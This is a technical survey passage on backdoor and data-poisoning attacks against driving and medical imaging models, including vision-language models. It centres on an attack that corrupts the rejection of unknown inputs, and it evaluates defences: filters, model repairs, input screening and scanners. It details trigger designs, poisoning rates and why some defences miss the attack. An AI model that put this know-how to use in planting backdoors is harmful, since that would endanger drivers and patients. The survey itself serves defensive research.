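A blank sign comes closer to an unknown input. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a trigger in the shape of a heart, in fluorescent ink that glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. In one version of the attack, the sign is blank except for the heart, and the attacker wants the model to report a stop sign. They tested two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, including questions about what the car should do. With the camera and the lamp 5 metres from the sign, the blank-sign version succeeded on 94.2% to 99.0% of 104 photographs, depending on the model and the training set.

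A system that can reject unknown signs should reject a blank one, so this is in effect a false acceptance. But the models tested had no reject option. The main results also don't include a clean model's response to a red heart on a white board. In addition, the attacker controls the whole training process. The attack's success rate fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres away. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to read it. However, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds.

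In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked software that finds lane markings. They added a trigger, such as a patch of mud or a traffic cone, to 10% of the training images and changed the labels so that the lanes were shifted, rotated or missing. On CULane, a large set of road images, digital mud patches had an average success rate of 76.4% against the LaneATT model. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 75.0% to 74.2%.

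They then photographed real cones in four closed-road environments, by day and by night, and tested the attack that shifts lanes sideways. The success rate, which they define as the share of lane points that the model places within 20 pixels of the attacker's target, was 57% on the 100 photographs. They report no results from a clean model for comparison, but this matters less here than for a vanishing sign, because a clean model might well miss a sign by chance but would rarely shift a whole lane by the 60 pixels that the attacker chose.

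Of these experiments, the same study comes closest to testing a check for unusual inputs. Liao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, to look for visual anomalies in a sample of 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. These low rates are not surprising, since cones and mud are common on roads and a detector of unknown inputs will usually accept a trigger that is a familiar object.

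*BadDreamer* (2026) extends the evidence to a car's planned path by attacking a world model, which predicts future video frames from past ones. After a small amount of poisoning, a yellow rider in view made the model predict a clear road, and the driving software that used this prediction planned a path without evasive action. The test used a single software pipeline and recorded clips from a front camera. The car's decisions could not change what the camera filmed next, so the experiment does not show whether a real car would correct itself as it came closer to the rider. The paper makes no claim about closed-loop driving, in which those decisions do affect later images, or about cars that combine several kinds of sensor.

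Older experiments gave conflicting results on how well physical triggers survive a change of viewpoint. In *Dangerous Cloaking*, Ma and colleagues (2022) used natural objects as triggers to hide targets from four object detectors. They found the attack very robust to distance, angle, movement and lighting in 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), however, fixed-pattern triggers weakened sharply as the angle and distance changed. The researchers overcame this by training on varied pictures of a natural object and using a real basketball as the trigger. The type of trigger may explain the conflicting results. The camera in *Detector Collapse* was never more than 5 metres from the trigger, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about 0.4 seconds.

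Lighting can also make a trigger fail. In *LaserGuider* (2024), a laser spot on a traffic sign did not work when it was too bright or too dim. Sometimes an overexposed blue spot looked like the slanted arrow on another sign, and the classifier returned that sign instead of the attacker's target. More recent work treats working from different viewpoints as a basic requirement for a trigger. *DETOUR* (2026), for example, compares attacks on object detectors partly by whether the trigger works from several fields of view and at any location.

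### What the Cityscapes test represents

BATOD's test on Cityscapes is the only one of these driving experiments that measures rejection. Its Poisoned-AUC of 2.3% had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points over ten runs, so chance is less of a concern than how closely the test resembles real driving.

Cityscapes contains more than 5,000 street images with fine annotations and 20,000 with coarse ones, from 50 cities. Taghavi and Mirzaei treated the frequent urban elements as inliers and grouped the less frequent classes under "other" as outliers. The Cityscapes annotators had already decided how to label these rarer classes, whereas an unforeseen object, such as a sofa in the lane, may resemble nothing in the dataset. The images also come from controlled weather conditions, so the test doesn't show how often heavy rain or low sun would make a familiar object look unknown.

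Taghavi and Mirzaei do not explain how they turned street scenes, which usually contain many objects, into inputs for a classifier that gives one label per image. If they used whole scenes, a picture with one rare object could still consist mostly of road and cars. If they cut out single objects, the test leaves out the earlier step in which another program finds each object and draws a box around it. In a real car, a backdoor or an ordinary error could make that step fail.

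The triggers are even less realistic. BATOD's out-triggers change each pixel by at most 4/255, or about 1.6% of the brightness range, and the pattern can cover the whole image. A sticker on a car could not reproduce a pattern that extends beyond the car, and ordinary changes in light would probably hide one so faint. The attacker would have to change the image between the camera and the classifier, and someone with that access could replace the image altogether without needing a backdoor.

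### From an unsuitable scan to a missed diagnosis

A hospital could place a check for unknown inputs in front of a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Unsuitable inputs would include a knee X-ray, an image blurred by movement, and a chest X-ray showing a rare tumour that was absent from the training images. If the check rejects an image, staff can repeat the scan or have a radiologist read the image without the program.

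False acceptance sends the image to the program, which can only output "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". "No pneumonia" may be correct for the chest with the tumour and still do harm if someone takes it to mean that the chest is healthy. The harm depends on how the program is used. A radiologist who reads every scan may still spot the tumour, although a reassuring result could make them less careful. If the program sets the order in which the radiologist reads scans, the patient may wait longer for a diagnosis. If it clears scans without a human reader, the tumour may go unnoticed.

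At first, false rejection mostly wastes time. Suppose a clinic takes 200 scans a day, two of them unsuitable, and the check catches both. If it also rejects 5% of the good scans, staff receive about 12 alarms a day, and one in six is real. If an attack raises the share of rejected good scans to 25%, they receive about 52 alarms a day, and one in 26 is real. Staff may then start to override the alarms without looking, which would let the two unsuitable scans through.

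An attacker could therefore get unsuitable scans accepted without disguising any of them. This only works if the backdoor's trigger appears on many good scans, for example because it is a mark that one make of scanner prints in the corner. Even then, staff might trace the alarms to that make of scanner and repair the check or switch it off.

### Healthy brains as the known class

BATOD's test on brain scans is not this kind of check. Taghavi and Mirzaei divided the ADNI data into six groups of 6,000 records and used the middle slice of each MRI scan. The inliers were people with normal cognition and people who reported memory concerns but performed normally on cognitive tests. The outliers were patients with Alzheimer's disease and three groups with mild cognitive impairment, one labelled early and one late.

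All of these outliers are ordinary scans of people with a diagnosis, so the test measures disease detection more than recognition of unfamiliar inputs. A false acceptance would pass a patient's scan as healthy, and a false rejection would send a healthy person for further tests. The results are a poor guide to what would happen with a blurred scan or a scan of the wrong body part.

The detector uses the classifier's confidence to separate patients with impairment from everyone else, and its AUC of 95.3% on clean scans is surprisingly high. If the classifier was trained only on the known classes, as BATOD's general method requires, it learned to separate two groups of people who both perform normally on cognitive tests, without any scans from impaired patients.

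One possible explanation is that the classifier recognised individual people. ADNI follows participants over time, so the data can include several scans of the same person. If a healthy participant's scans were split between the training and test sets, the classifier could be confident about the test scans because it had trained on others of the same brain. It would be less confident about most patients simply because it had not trained on scans of their brains. Taghavi and Mirzaei's description of the dataset does not mention keeping each person's scans in the same set. If they did not, the attack may have disrupted a detector of unfamiliar people, and its Poisoned-AUC of 1.9% would be weak evidence about disease detection.

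### Poisoned models for X-rays and tissue slides

Research on ordinary backdoors in medical imaging covers much more than brain scans. *StealthMark* (2026), which uses a backdoor to prove who owns a model, mentions earlier attacks on models that check chest X-rays for several diseases and on models trained on medical images and text. It also cites evidence that segmentation models, which outline regions such as organs or tumours, are highly vulnerable.

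*Birds look like cars* (2025) reports results for bone X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The target is PIP-Net, a classifier designed to show people which parts of an image led to its decision. The attacker fine-tunes the network on images with four different triggers, placed in random corners. The triggers changed about 85% of predictions, and the attack lowered accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

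That success rate includes any changed prediction. For bone X-rays, it combines abnormal scans that the model classifies as normal with normal scans that it classifies as abnormal, although missing an abnormality is usually more dangerous. A hospital that had measured the network's accuracy before the attack might notice a 5-point drop. This attacker also controls the fine-tuning, so the result does not show what someone could do by supplying images alone.

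*BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors in medical foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The experiments cover three sets of chest X-rays and three of tissue images, including colorectal cancer and tumours of the digestive system. The trigger combines faint noise over the whole image with a 24-by-24-pixel patch in the bottom left corner. Each class serves as the target in turn, and the reported results are averages over all of them, so they again combine cases where a diseased sample is classified as healthy with cases where a healthy sample is classified as diseased.

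The attacks in both papers add triggers to image files. A patch in a corner is easy to insert that way, but software that crops an X-ray to the lungs would probably remove it. The attacks also aim to change the predicted class, so they don't directly show whether a poisoned model would still reject an unfamiliar scan. BATOD's ADNI test is the only one of these medical experiments to measure rejection, and it includes no truly unsuitable scans.

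### What an attacker would need

The attacker needs access to a lot of training data or to the training itself. Liao and colleagues poisoned 10% of CULane's 88,000 training images, or about 8,800. An outsider could hardly slip that many into a car maker's own recordings, but a company that labels the recordings might handle all of them.

Medical datasets can be much smaller than driving datasets. The two inlier groups in the ADNI test contain 12,000 records in total, so poisoning 10% would take at most 1,200, and one hospital could plausibly supply that many to a shared dataset. BATOD's out-triggers also require fewer copies of each image in the ADNI set-up, because only two are needed when there are two known classes. People inside the hospital may also have access. *StealthMark* describes a typical process in which physicians annotate the data and assess the finished model, while AI developers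 train it.

The trigger must then reach the classifier intact. On a road, the best evidence that triggers work is for visible objects and markings at close range. In a hospital, it would usually be easier to alter the image file, but that requires access to the hospital's systems, and an intruder who can change files could also swap two patients' scans without a backdoor. A backdoor would be more useful if the patient could carry the trigger into the scanner, for example as an object on the skin that is visible on an X-ray. The experiments with ADNI, PIP-Net and medical foundation models did not test this.

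The attacker also has to know which inputs to target. This is simple on a road, where someone can leave a sofa in the lane with the trigger attached. It is harder in a hospital, because an outsider seldom knows in advance which patient has a rare tumour or which scan will come out blurred. Patients who want to hide a known condition, perhaps from an insurer, do know which scan to target, but they would need help from someone who had planted the backdoor.

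Many ordinary safeguards do not depend on the poisoned classifier. Radar may detect the obstacle, and a map may record that a stop sign stands at the junction. In a hospital, the scan's file usually names the body part, the radiographer can check the picture before the patient leaves, and the radiologist can compare it with earlier scans. These checks work best against obvious mismatches, such as a knee in place of a chest, and less well when the image otherwise looks normal, such as a sharp chest X-ray with a small tumour. Few publicly available backdoor detection tools are ready for healthcare security teams to install, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026).

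As of October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a real backdoor attack on a driving or medical imaging system. None of the three poisoning cases in the NIST taxonomy involved either kind of system. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a backdoor would be hard to recognise after an accident. Models also miss obstacles and tumours without any attack. To identify a backdoor, an investigator would need the original image and the model, and would have to test whether the error disappeared when the trigger was removed.

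## Cleaning the data, repairing the model and screening inputs

A developer has the best chance of stopping a poisoning attack before training, when the poisoned images are still files they can delete. The simplest precaution is to record each image's supplier and hash. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, comparing hashes exposes content that changed after the publisher collected it, for example because an attacker bought the domain. Hashes don't help against a supplier whose images were poisoned from the start, but the record of suppliers limits the damage, because a developer who finds a few bad images can inspect everything else from the same source.

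The records should also cover any auxiliary outliers and the images that set the threshold, since an attacker could poison those instead.

### Filters that look for unusual images

Developers cannot tell from an image's provenance whether it contains poison, so they also run statistical filters. In an early test of this idea, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) planted backdoors in face recognition networks by adding as few as five pictures to about 600,000, and then tried three defences, with discouraging results.

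The first defence, counting the pictures under each label, did not work because the counts were very uneven even without poison. The second removed the 5% of training pictures farthest from the average of them all. None of the roughly 30,000 pictures removed was poisoned. A likely reason is that the filter compared raw pixels, and a face with glasses added differs less from the average than many clean pictures do. The third defence used a network whose first 37 layers came from clean data. For one glasses trigger, the attacker needed 57 poisoned pictures to succeed 90% of the time against an ordinary network, and between 577 and 1,154 against this one. With a random pattern as the trigger, 11 poisoned pictures were enough.

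Later filters compare images by the features that a trained network computes, one label at a time. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method that researchers still use, for example on models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). It has four steps:

1. The developer trains a network on the suspect data.
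2. For each label, the developer computes the features R(x) of every image with that label and subtracts their average R̂.
3. A singular value decomposition finds the direction v along which these centred features vary most.
4. Each image gets the score ((R(x) − R̂)·v)². The developer removes the images with the highest scores and trains again.

The method assumes that the poison shifts the features far enough to dominate the variation within a label. Suppose clean road signs vary most along one direction, with a variance of 9. The trigger shifts the features by a distance Δ along another direction, where clean signs have a variance of 1. If a share ε of the images is poisoned, the variance along the trigger's direction becomes 1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ². The filter picks that direction only if this variance exceeds 9. Δ must therefore be more than 9.4 with 10% poison and more than 28.4 with 1%, so a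 small amount of poison is much harder to find.

Tran and colleagues report that they removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the error rate on triggered test images was within 1% of a clean network's. Their attacker used visible triggers and false labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the same filter on poisoned images whose features hardly differ from those of clean ones. The filter was given the class to search and picked out 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it found no poisoned images, although 135 images picked at random would include about 17 on average.

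Activation clustering also works label by label. A developer takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* explains that the network recognises a real speed-limit sign by its own features, but gives a stamped stop sign the same label because of the trigger plus features of a stop sign. The two kinds of image should therefore form separate clusters.

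But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means always returns two clusters, whether or not there is any poison. The developer therefore needs a rule for deciding when the split is suspicious. A common choice is the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets scored as high as sets that contained triggered images, and some scored higher. That experiment used triggers discovered in unpoisoned models, so it does not measure how well clustering finds planted poison, but it does suggest that false alarms are common. The 2021 overview adds that clustering separates poisoned images poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

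According to Jia and colleagues, both methods assume that the poisoned images form a separate cluster or a group of outliers under one shared label. BATOD, the backdoor aimed at rejection, spreads its poisoned images evenly across all labels. On CIFAR-10, each label keeps 4,500 untouched images and gains 250 with in-triggers and 250 with out-triggers. Each label still has 5,000 images, as it did before the attack, so counting the images under each label would not reveal the attack. The two feature-based filters could still work, because 10% of the images under every label are poisoned and the in-trigger images under each label share a pattern. Taghavi and Mirzaei's tables of defences include neither filter.

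### One image under every label

The copies that BATOD uses for its out-triggers are easy to find without statistics. On CIFAR-10, they form 250 groups of ten identical images, one under each of the ten labels. Clean datasets sometimes contain the same image under two labels by mistake, but hardly ever under all ten. A short script that hashes the images and lists identical ones with conflicting labels should find all 2,500 samples within minutes. Images are often resized or recompressed before they enter a dataset, so it is safer to look for near-duplicates too. There appears to be no published test of this check against BATOD, but it follows directly from how the attack works.

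More general filters check whether an image's label fits, for example by giving each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2022) notes that this fails when there is enough poison for an attacked sample's neighbours to be poisoned too. BATOD's copies are an extreme case. The nine nearest neighbours of each copy are the other nine copies, which all have different labels, so no label is the most common. A developer should treat such a tie as a warning sign of poisoning in itself.

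Li and colleagues' own filter models each class as a mixture of several groups and does not need any clean data. It evaluates the whole dataset D by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = ½ · log|D| · (number of parameters) − log-likelihood

A lower BIC is better. For each group in turn, the filter checks whether BIC falls when it moves samples to a class that explains them better or deletes the group. A photograph of a car labelled "pedestrian" should fit the "car" model better, and so move to that class. Li and colleagues designed the filter to counter attacks that lower overall accuracy and explicitly excluded backdoors, so using it against backdoors is an extrapolation.

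Neither check would catch the in-trigger images, because they keep the label of the photograph the attacker distorted to make them. This gap is serious because in-triggers alone get most unknown objects accepted in both of the preprint's conflicting ablations. Removing the duplicates should therefore protect known objects from rejection, but disguised unknown objects could still be accepted. The distortion is a better clue. In-trigger images make up 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so a person who looked at 100 random images would see about five that were badly warped, rotated or blurred, with only a 0.6% chance of seeing none.

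Developers who train with auxiliary outliers can run the same comparison between the outlier set and the training set. An example labelled as an outlier probably shows a cyclist if its nearest neighbours are all cyclists from the training set.

### Seven ways to remove a backdoor

If poisoned data gets past the filters, defenders can still act during training or just after it. Taghavi and Mirzaei tested seven such defences. One changes the training, and the other six use a small set of clean, labelled images to repair the trained model.

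Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on the observation that a network learns poisoned samples faster than clean ones. It sets aside the samples whose loss falls fastest in the first epochs, then trains the network to misclassify them, which breaks the link between the trigger and the label.

Two methods remove parts of the network. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) slightly disturbs the neurons' weights and deletes the neurons that most easily cause errors, because backdoor neurons tend to be unusually sensitive to such changes. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) first trains the network to misclassify clean images so that it forgets them. It then retrains the network's filters on the same images to identify which filters are unnecessary for clean data, and prunes them.

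Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to respond to the same parts of each image as the copy does. The neural polarizer defence (NPD) keeps the original weights unchanged and inserts a small layer trained to filter out the trigger's features while letting the rest through.

The last two methods search for something like the trigger and train against it. I-BAU (adversarial unlearning with an implicit hypergradient) looks for a single perturbation that makes the model mislabel many clean images, then trains the model to label the perturbed images correctly. It repeats these steps, accounting for how each change to the model would change the best perturbation. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) looks for perturbed images to which the backdoored model and the partly repaired one give the same wrong label, since those are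 the most likely to exploit the backdoor. It then trains the repaired model to stop giving them that label.

All seven define success by class labels, so a repair counts as successful if the model again classifies a stop sign carrying the trigger as a stop sign. None of them trains on unknown objects or checks how confident the model is about them. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes a newer repair that reconstructs the trigger, relabels images that carry it with their source class, and retrains the model. It has the same limitation, because an unknown object, such as a sofa in the lane, has no source class.

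These methods are particularly ill-suited to BATOD's out-trigger. The trigger is meant to leave the top class unchanged and only lower its probability, so there is no wrong label for I-BAU or SAU to detect. It also breaks ABL's assumption that poisoned images are the easiest to learn. The loss on the contradictory copies stays high throughout training, which makes them look like the hardest images.

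Repairing a model's ability to reject unknown objects would need a different training target. A developer who suspected a particular trigger could stamp it on known objects and train the model to give the correct label, then stamp it on unknown objects and train the model to give all known classes equal probability, as in outlier exposure. The developer would first have to find the trigger, which is difficult.

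### How little the repairs restored

These are the Poisoned-AUCs that Taghavi and Mirzaei report after each defence. The last column gives BadNets for comparison.

| Defence | BATOD, Cityscapes | BATOD, PubFig | BATOD, ADNI | BadNets, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 55.3% |
| NAD | 9.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 55.7% |
| ABL | 13.2% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 66.0% |
| ANP | 13.9% | 11.4% | 9.9% | 65.2% |
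| SAU | 11.1% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 66.4% |
| I-BAU | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| NPD | 14.2% | 14.5% | 9.8% | 77.0% |
| RNP | 11.7% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |

No defence in the table brings Poisoned-AUC against BATOD close to 50%, let alone to the 84% that the Cityscapes detector reaches on clean images. Replacing MSP with ODIN, nearest neighbours or a Gaussian mixture as the familiarity score did not help either. With those scores, the highest Poisoned-AUC on Cityscapes after any of the seven defences was 19.7%.

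A repair designed to correct labels can also restore familiarity scores. After NPD, the model with the BadNets backdoor had a Poisoned-AUC of 77.0% and a Benign-AUC of 78.6%, so the trigger had almost no effect left. This makes sense if one shortcut caused both the wrong label and the misleading score.

The preprint's accuracy table is too unreliable for a useful comparison between these scores and the accuracy on triggered images. For BadNets, all seven accuracies after defence differ from the Poisoned-AUCs in the CIFAR-10 table only in their first digit (87.6 and 67.6 for NAD, for example), which would almost never happen if the two had been measured separately.

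In-triggers alone also worked after the repairs. The two ablation tables again give different figures, but the highest Poisoned-AUC for in-triggers after any of the seven defences is 26.6%. If only the unknown objects carried triggers and the threshold accepted 95% of clean inliers, the system would still accept at least 72% of the unknown objects.

Taghavi and Mirzaei also tried adversarial training, in which the model trains on perturbed images with their correct labels. The Poisoned-AUC on Cityscapes rose to 19.1% in one table and 14.6% in another. In each table, this was higher than with any of the seven defences, although adversarial training is meant to counter perturbations, not backdoors.

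Seven such different repairs may all have stopped at a similar point because BATOD's triggers also fool clean models, though nobody appears to have tested this. If they do, a repair could remove the backdoor completely and the AUC would still stay low. The table therefore shows that the repairs do not restore rejection, but it is weak evidence that they leave the backdoor in place.

ANP on vision transformers is the one clear exception. It raised the Poisoned-AUC from 5.2% to 53.1% on a transformer trained from scratch, and from 4.6% to 49.4% on a pre-trained one. The other six defences left both models below 15%. Taghavi and Mirzaei write that BATOD bypasses ANP, but the two ANP results contradict this. The table's caption gives CIFAR-10 as the known data, but one row repeats the preprint's CIFAR-100 results, so the dataset is uncertain.

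An AUC near 50% is still a failure. If triggered known and unknown objects have the same distribution of scores, every threshold treats them alike, so a system that accepts 90% of the triggered cars also accepts 90% of the triggered sofas. In that case, ANP would have stopped the reversal without restoring any ability to tell known objects from unknown ones. The scores from the detector with an AUC of 5% are more informative, because someone who knew that every input carried a trigger could reverse them to separate the two groups.

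It is unclear how much weight such comparisons deserve. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. They found that effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up, and they criticise biased choices of settings and incomplete experiments. The BATOD paper tested defences against its own attack, so there was little reason to tune them for rejection.

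AUROC can measure different things in newer papers. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.897 for its method, TRACE, at separating triggered images from clean ones. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for separating backdoored models from clean ones. Neither measures how well a defended system rejects objects from unknown classes.

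### Screening inputs with STRIP

A defender who cannot change the model can still examine each input before trusting the result. STRIP is the best-known method. It blends the incoming image with several clean images from different classes and looks at the predictions for the blends. The predictions for an ordinary photograph vary, because the added images compete with it. An image with a BadNets trigger gets the attacker's label every time. STRIP measures this by the average entropy of the predictions over N blends:

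H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ pₙₖ log pₙₖ

Here pₙₖ is the probability of class k for blend n. STRIP flags the input if H is unusually low.

With four classes, a typical blend of a clean car might give the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an entropy of 1.09. A BadNets trigger that keeps one class at 0.99 lowers the entropy to about 0.07, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates the two. An out-trigger pushes the probabilities towards 0.25 each, which raises the entropy towards its maximum of 1.39, so STRIP would score this image as even safer than the clean one.

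A second cut-off for unusually high entropy might fix this, but the defender would have to distinguish an out-trigger from a real unknown object, which also produces uncertain predictions. Blending could help, because a sofa blended with a clear photograph of a pedestrian should sometimes be classified as a pedestrian, whereas a strong out-trigger would keep the predictions uncertain for every blend. This suggestion rests only on the logic of the method, and it depends on the trigger surviving the blending.

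In principle, STRIP is much better suited to in-triggers, since they make the model confident that an image belongs to one class. But Taghavi and Mirzaei report that images with their triggers produced a range of entropies similar to that of an unaffected model. They show this in a chart but don't give the share of triggered images that STRIP would flag. The result may be because the triggers are faint and blending makes them fainter.

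*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) proposes a screening method that needs neither the model's internals nor clean images. It tests which regions of the input cause the suspicious prediction and cleans only those. To apply such a method to rejection, a defender would have to monitor the familiarity score as well as the label, because removing an out-trigger changes the score but not the top class.

### Does a second detector help?

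A separate detector of unusual inputs can serve as a backup, but its usefulness depends on where its features come from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) tests a detector that compares each input with a small set of clean samples. The score starts at 1 and falls with the input's distance from the average of those samples. It falls further if few of those samples have feature vectors of similar length to the input's.

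The method averaged an AUROC of 96.7% at flagging inputs with ordinary backdoor triggers, compared with 70.3% for STRIP and 54.9% for MSP. MSP's low score is expected, because these triggers make the model confident. GEM, another baseline, is reported to catch 91.6% of triggered inputs while flagging 5% of clean ones. That would require an AUROC of at least 87%, but the table gives 58.1%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

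The detector in this test relied on the backdoored models, since Fu and colleagues took its features from them. It worked because the triggers left traces in those features. An attack on rejection might not leave the same traces if it trained the network to give disguised sofas features close to those of real cars.

Doing without a network's features is a poor solution. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, with one class known and the other nine unknown, the detector's average AUROC was 68.0%. With features from a separate network pre-trained on ImageNet, plus 100 unlabelled samples of mixed data, it reached 96.2%. A defender would therefore do best to use a separate, trusted network and trusted reference images, and never retrain that network on the suspect data.

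Such a detector should catch a sofa that passes as a known object only because of poisoned training, because the second network never learned the trigger. It might miss a perturbation that fools networks in general. Requiring both detectors to accept an input also increases false rejections. If each independently rejects 5% of clean known objects, the pair rejects nearly 10%. Nor does the requirement protect against attacks that cause false rejections, because an attacker needs to fool only one detector to have a known object rejected. The two detectors would then disagree, and a system could send inputs with such disagreements to a person.

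### Robust detectors are not yet backdoor defences

One defense against transferable perturbations is to make the second detector resist them. *RODEO*, presented in 2024 and posted as a preprint in January 2025, is one of the stronger attempts. It uses a text-guided image generator to turn images of known objects into similar-looking outliers, such as a broken screw for a class of screws. The classifier then trains on perturbed versions of the original images and the outliers, with one extra class for the outliers. At test time, its output for this extra class is the anomaly score.

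The evaluation perturbed both known and unknown images, by up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10. These are the average AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the known data:

| Detector | Clean images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with MSP | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training without outliers | 80.5% | 18.9% |
| ALOE | 97.8% | 5.0% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 69.1% |
| RODEO | 93.2% | 69.5% |

RODEO's lead over ATD, an earlier robust detector, is tiny here but larger with CIFAR-100 as the known data (64.7% against 54.8%). Robustness also reduces performance on clean images. On brain scans, RODEO scored 76.3% on clean images and 68.4% on perturbed ones, while the detector that did best on clean scans fell from 99.9% to 1.5% when the scans were perturbed. On MVTec AD, which contains photographs of manufactured products and their defects, RODEO scored 61.5% on clean images and 14.9% on perturbed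 ones, so it would be of little use on a production line.

In the second row of the table, perturbations without any poisoned data reduced an adversarially trained classifier's score to 18.9%, almost the same as the 19.1% that BATOD produced on Cityscapes. The datasets differ, and the attacker in the RODEO tests was stronger because it computed a new perturbation for each image. Still, the similar scores are consistent with the suspicion that BATOD's triggers would do much of their damage without poisoned training data.

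None of this tests RODEO against a backdoor, because the training data were clean and the attacker changed images only after training. A poisoned training set could teach the model to respond to a trigger, which a perturbation computed after training cannot do. A trigger such as a yellow sticker could also change pixels by far more than 8/255. RODEO makes its outliers from the training images, so poisoned images could contaminate the outliers too. A fair test would train RODEO on BATOD's poisoned data and compare it with one trained on clean data, using the same triggered images.

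### What a defender can do now

A developer who holds the data and trains the model has the most options. The developer should start with the easiest checks, which are to verify the hashes, search for near-duplicates with conflicting labels, and look at a random sample from each supplier. Spectral signatures or activation clustering are worth running next, on every label. The developer should also collect a few known and unknown images that never pass through an outside supplier, and use them to set the threshold. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of 1,000 trusted inliers, the acceptance rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The trusted images can also serve as the reference set for a second detector.

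A customer who outsources training can check the provider's work. Jia and colleagues split the training into short stretches and have several cloud providers repeat some of them. Honest providers return similar updates, while a provider that is planting a backdoor returns a different one. When half of the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of them, and it remained accurate with only three providers. It makes no assumption about labels or triggers, so it should in principle also expose a provider who corrupts the model's rejection of unknown inputs. It requires that malicious providers neither cooperate nor plant the same backdoor. It also offers no protection if the customer's own dataset is poisoned, because even honest providers would then train the same backdoor into the model.

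Someone who receives a finished model and has some clean images can apply one of the repairs, but should then test both accuracy and outlier rejection. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, even a test without triggers would have exposed BATOD, because the backdoored detector's Benign-AUC was only 39.1%. If the defender also has trusted outliers, further training with outlier exposure trains rejection directly, although it may not remove a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those outliers. For a safety-critical system, it may be better to discard the model and train a new one on data that has passed the checks.

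A user who can only send inputs and read the outputs depends on screening. If the service returns probabilities, the user can run STRIP with a low and a high cut-off and place an independent detector in front of the service. If it returns only a label or a rejection, the independent detector is the better choice, and the user should log every disagreement between the detector and the service. A cluster of disagreements at one junction, or from one scanner, is a good reason to look for a trigger there.

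## Scanning a finished model for a hidden backdoor

A customer who buys a classifier usually gets the finished model without its training data, so they cannot filter out poisoned images. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who has a model from an untrusted supplier and only a few clean images, and must decide whether the model contains a backdoor before putting it into a safety-critical system. Most programs that help with this decision, called scanners, look for a class that inputs can reach too easily, but a backdoor aimed at rejection may not have such a class. TRODO, the scanner from Mirzaei and colleagues, instead examines how the model responds to unfamiliar images.

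### A class that is too easy to reach

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that forces any image into a given class. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, use a search of the same kind to recover triggers. It has a mask m, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern p to put there:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each class c, the search minimises

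(average loss of x′ on label c) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term pushes the altered images into class c, and the second keeps the mask small. In a clean street classifier, it might take a patch of 150 pixels to get every picture labeled "pedestrian", and about as many for each of the other classes. If nine pixels are enough for "road sign", the scanner flags that class, because an attacker may have trained the model to give that label to any picture containing a small sticker.

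MM-BD, a 2024 method from Hang Wang and colleagues, needs no clean images. It starts from random inputs and adjusts them to find the largest margin by which each class can beat the others:

r_c = maxₓ [z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x)]

Suppose a model gives a clear picture of any class a logit of 8 for the true class and 1 for each other class, a margin of 7. If a trigger adds 10 to the "road sign" logit, a road sign with the trigger has a margin of 17. MM-BD flags the model because 17 is an outlier among the classes' margins.

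Both methods compare classes, so they can fail when an attack affects every class in the same way. BATOD spreads its in-trigger images over every label. Suppose its in-trigger adds 10 to whichever logit is already highest. All four classes then have a margin of 17, and none stands out. Neural Cleanse finds no small pattern either, because this trigger makes the model more confident without moving images to another class. The out-trigger has no target class. The two scanners might work if the attacker gives all the in-trigger images one label, for example to make a car classify a sofa as a road sign, because that creates a target class.

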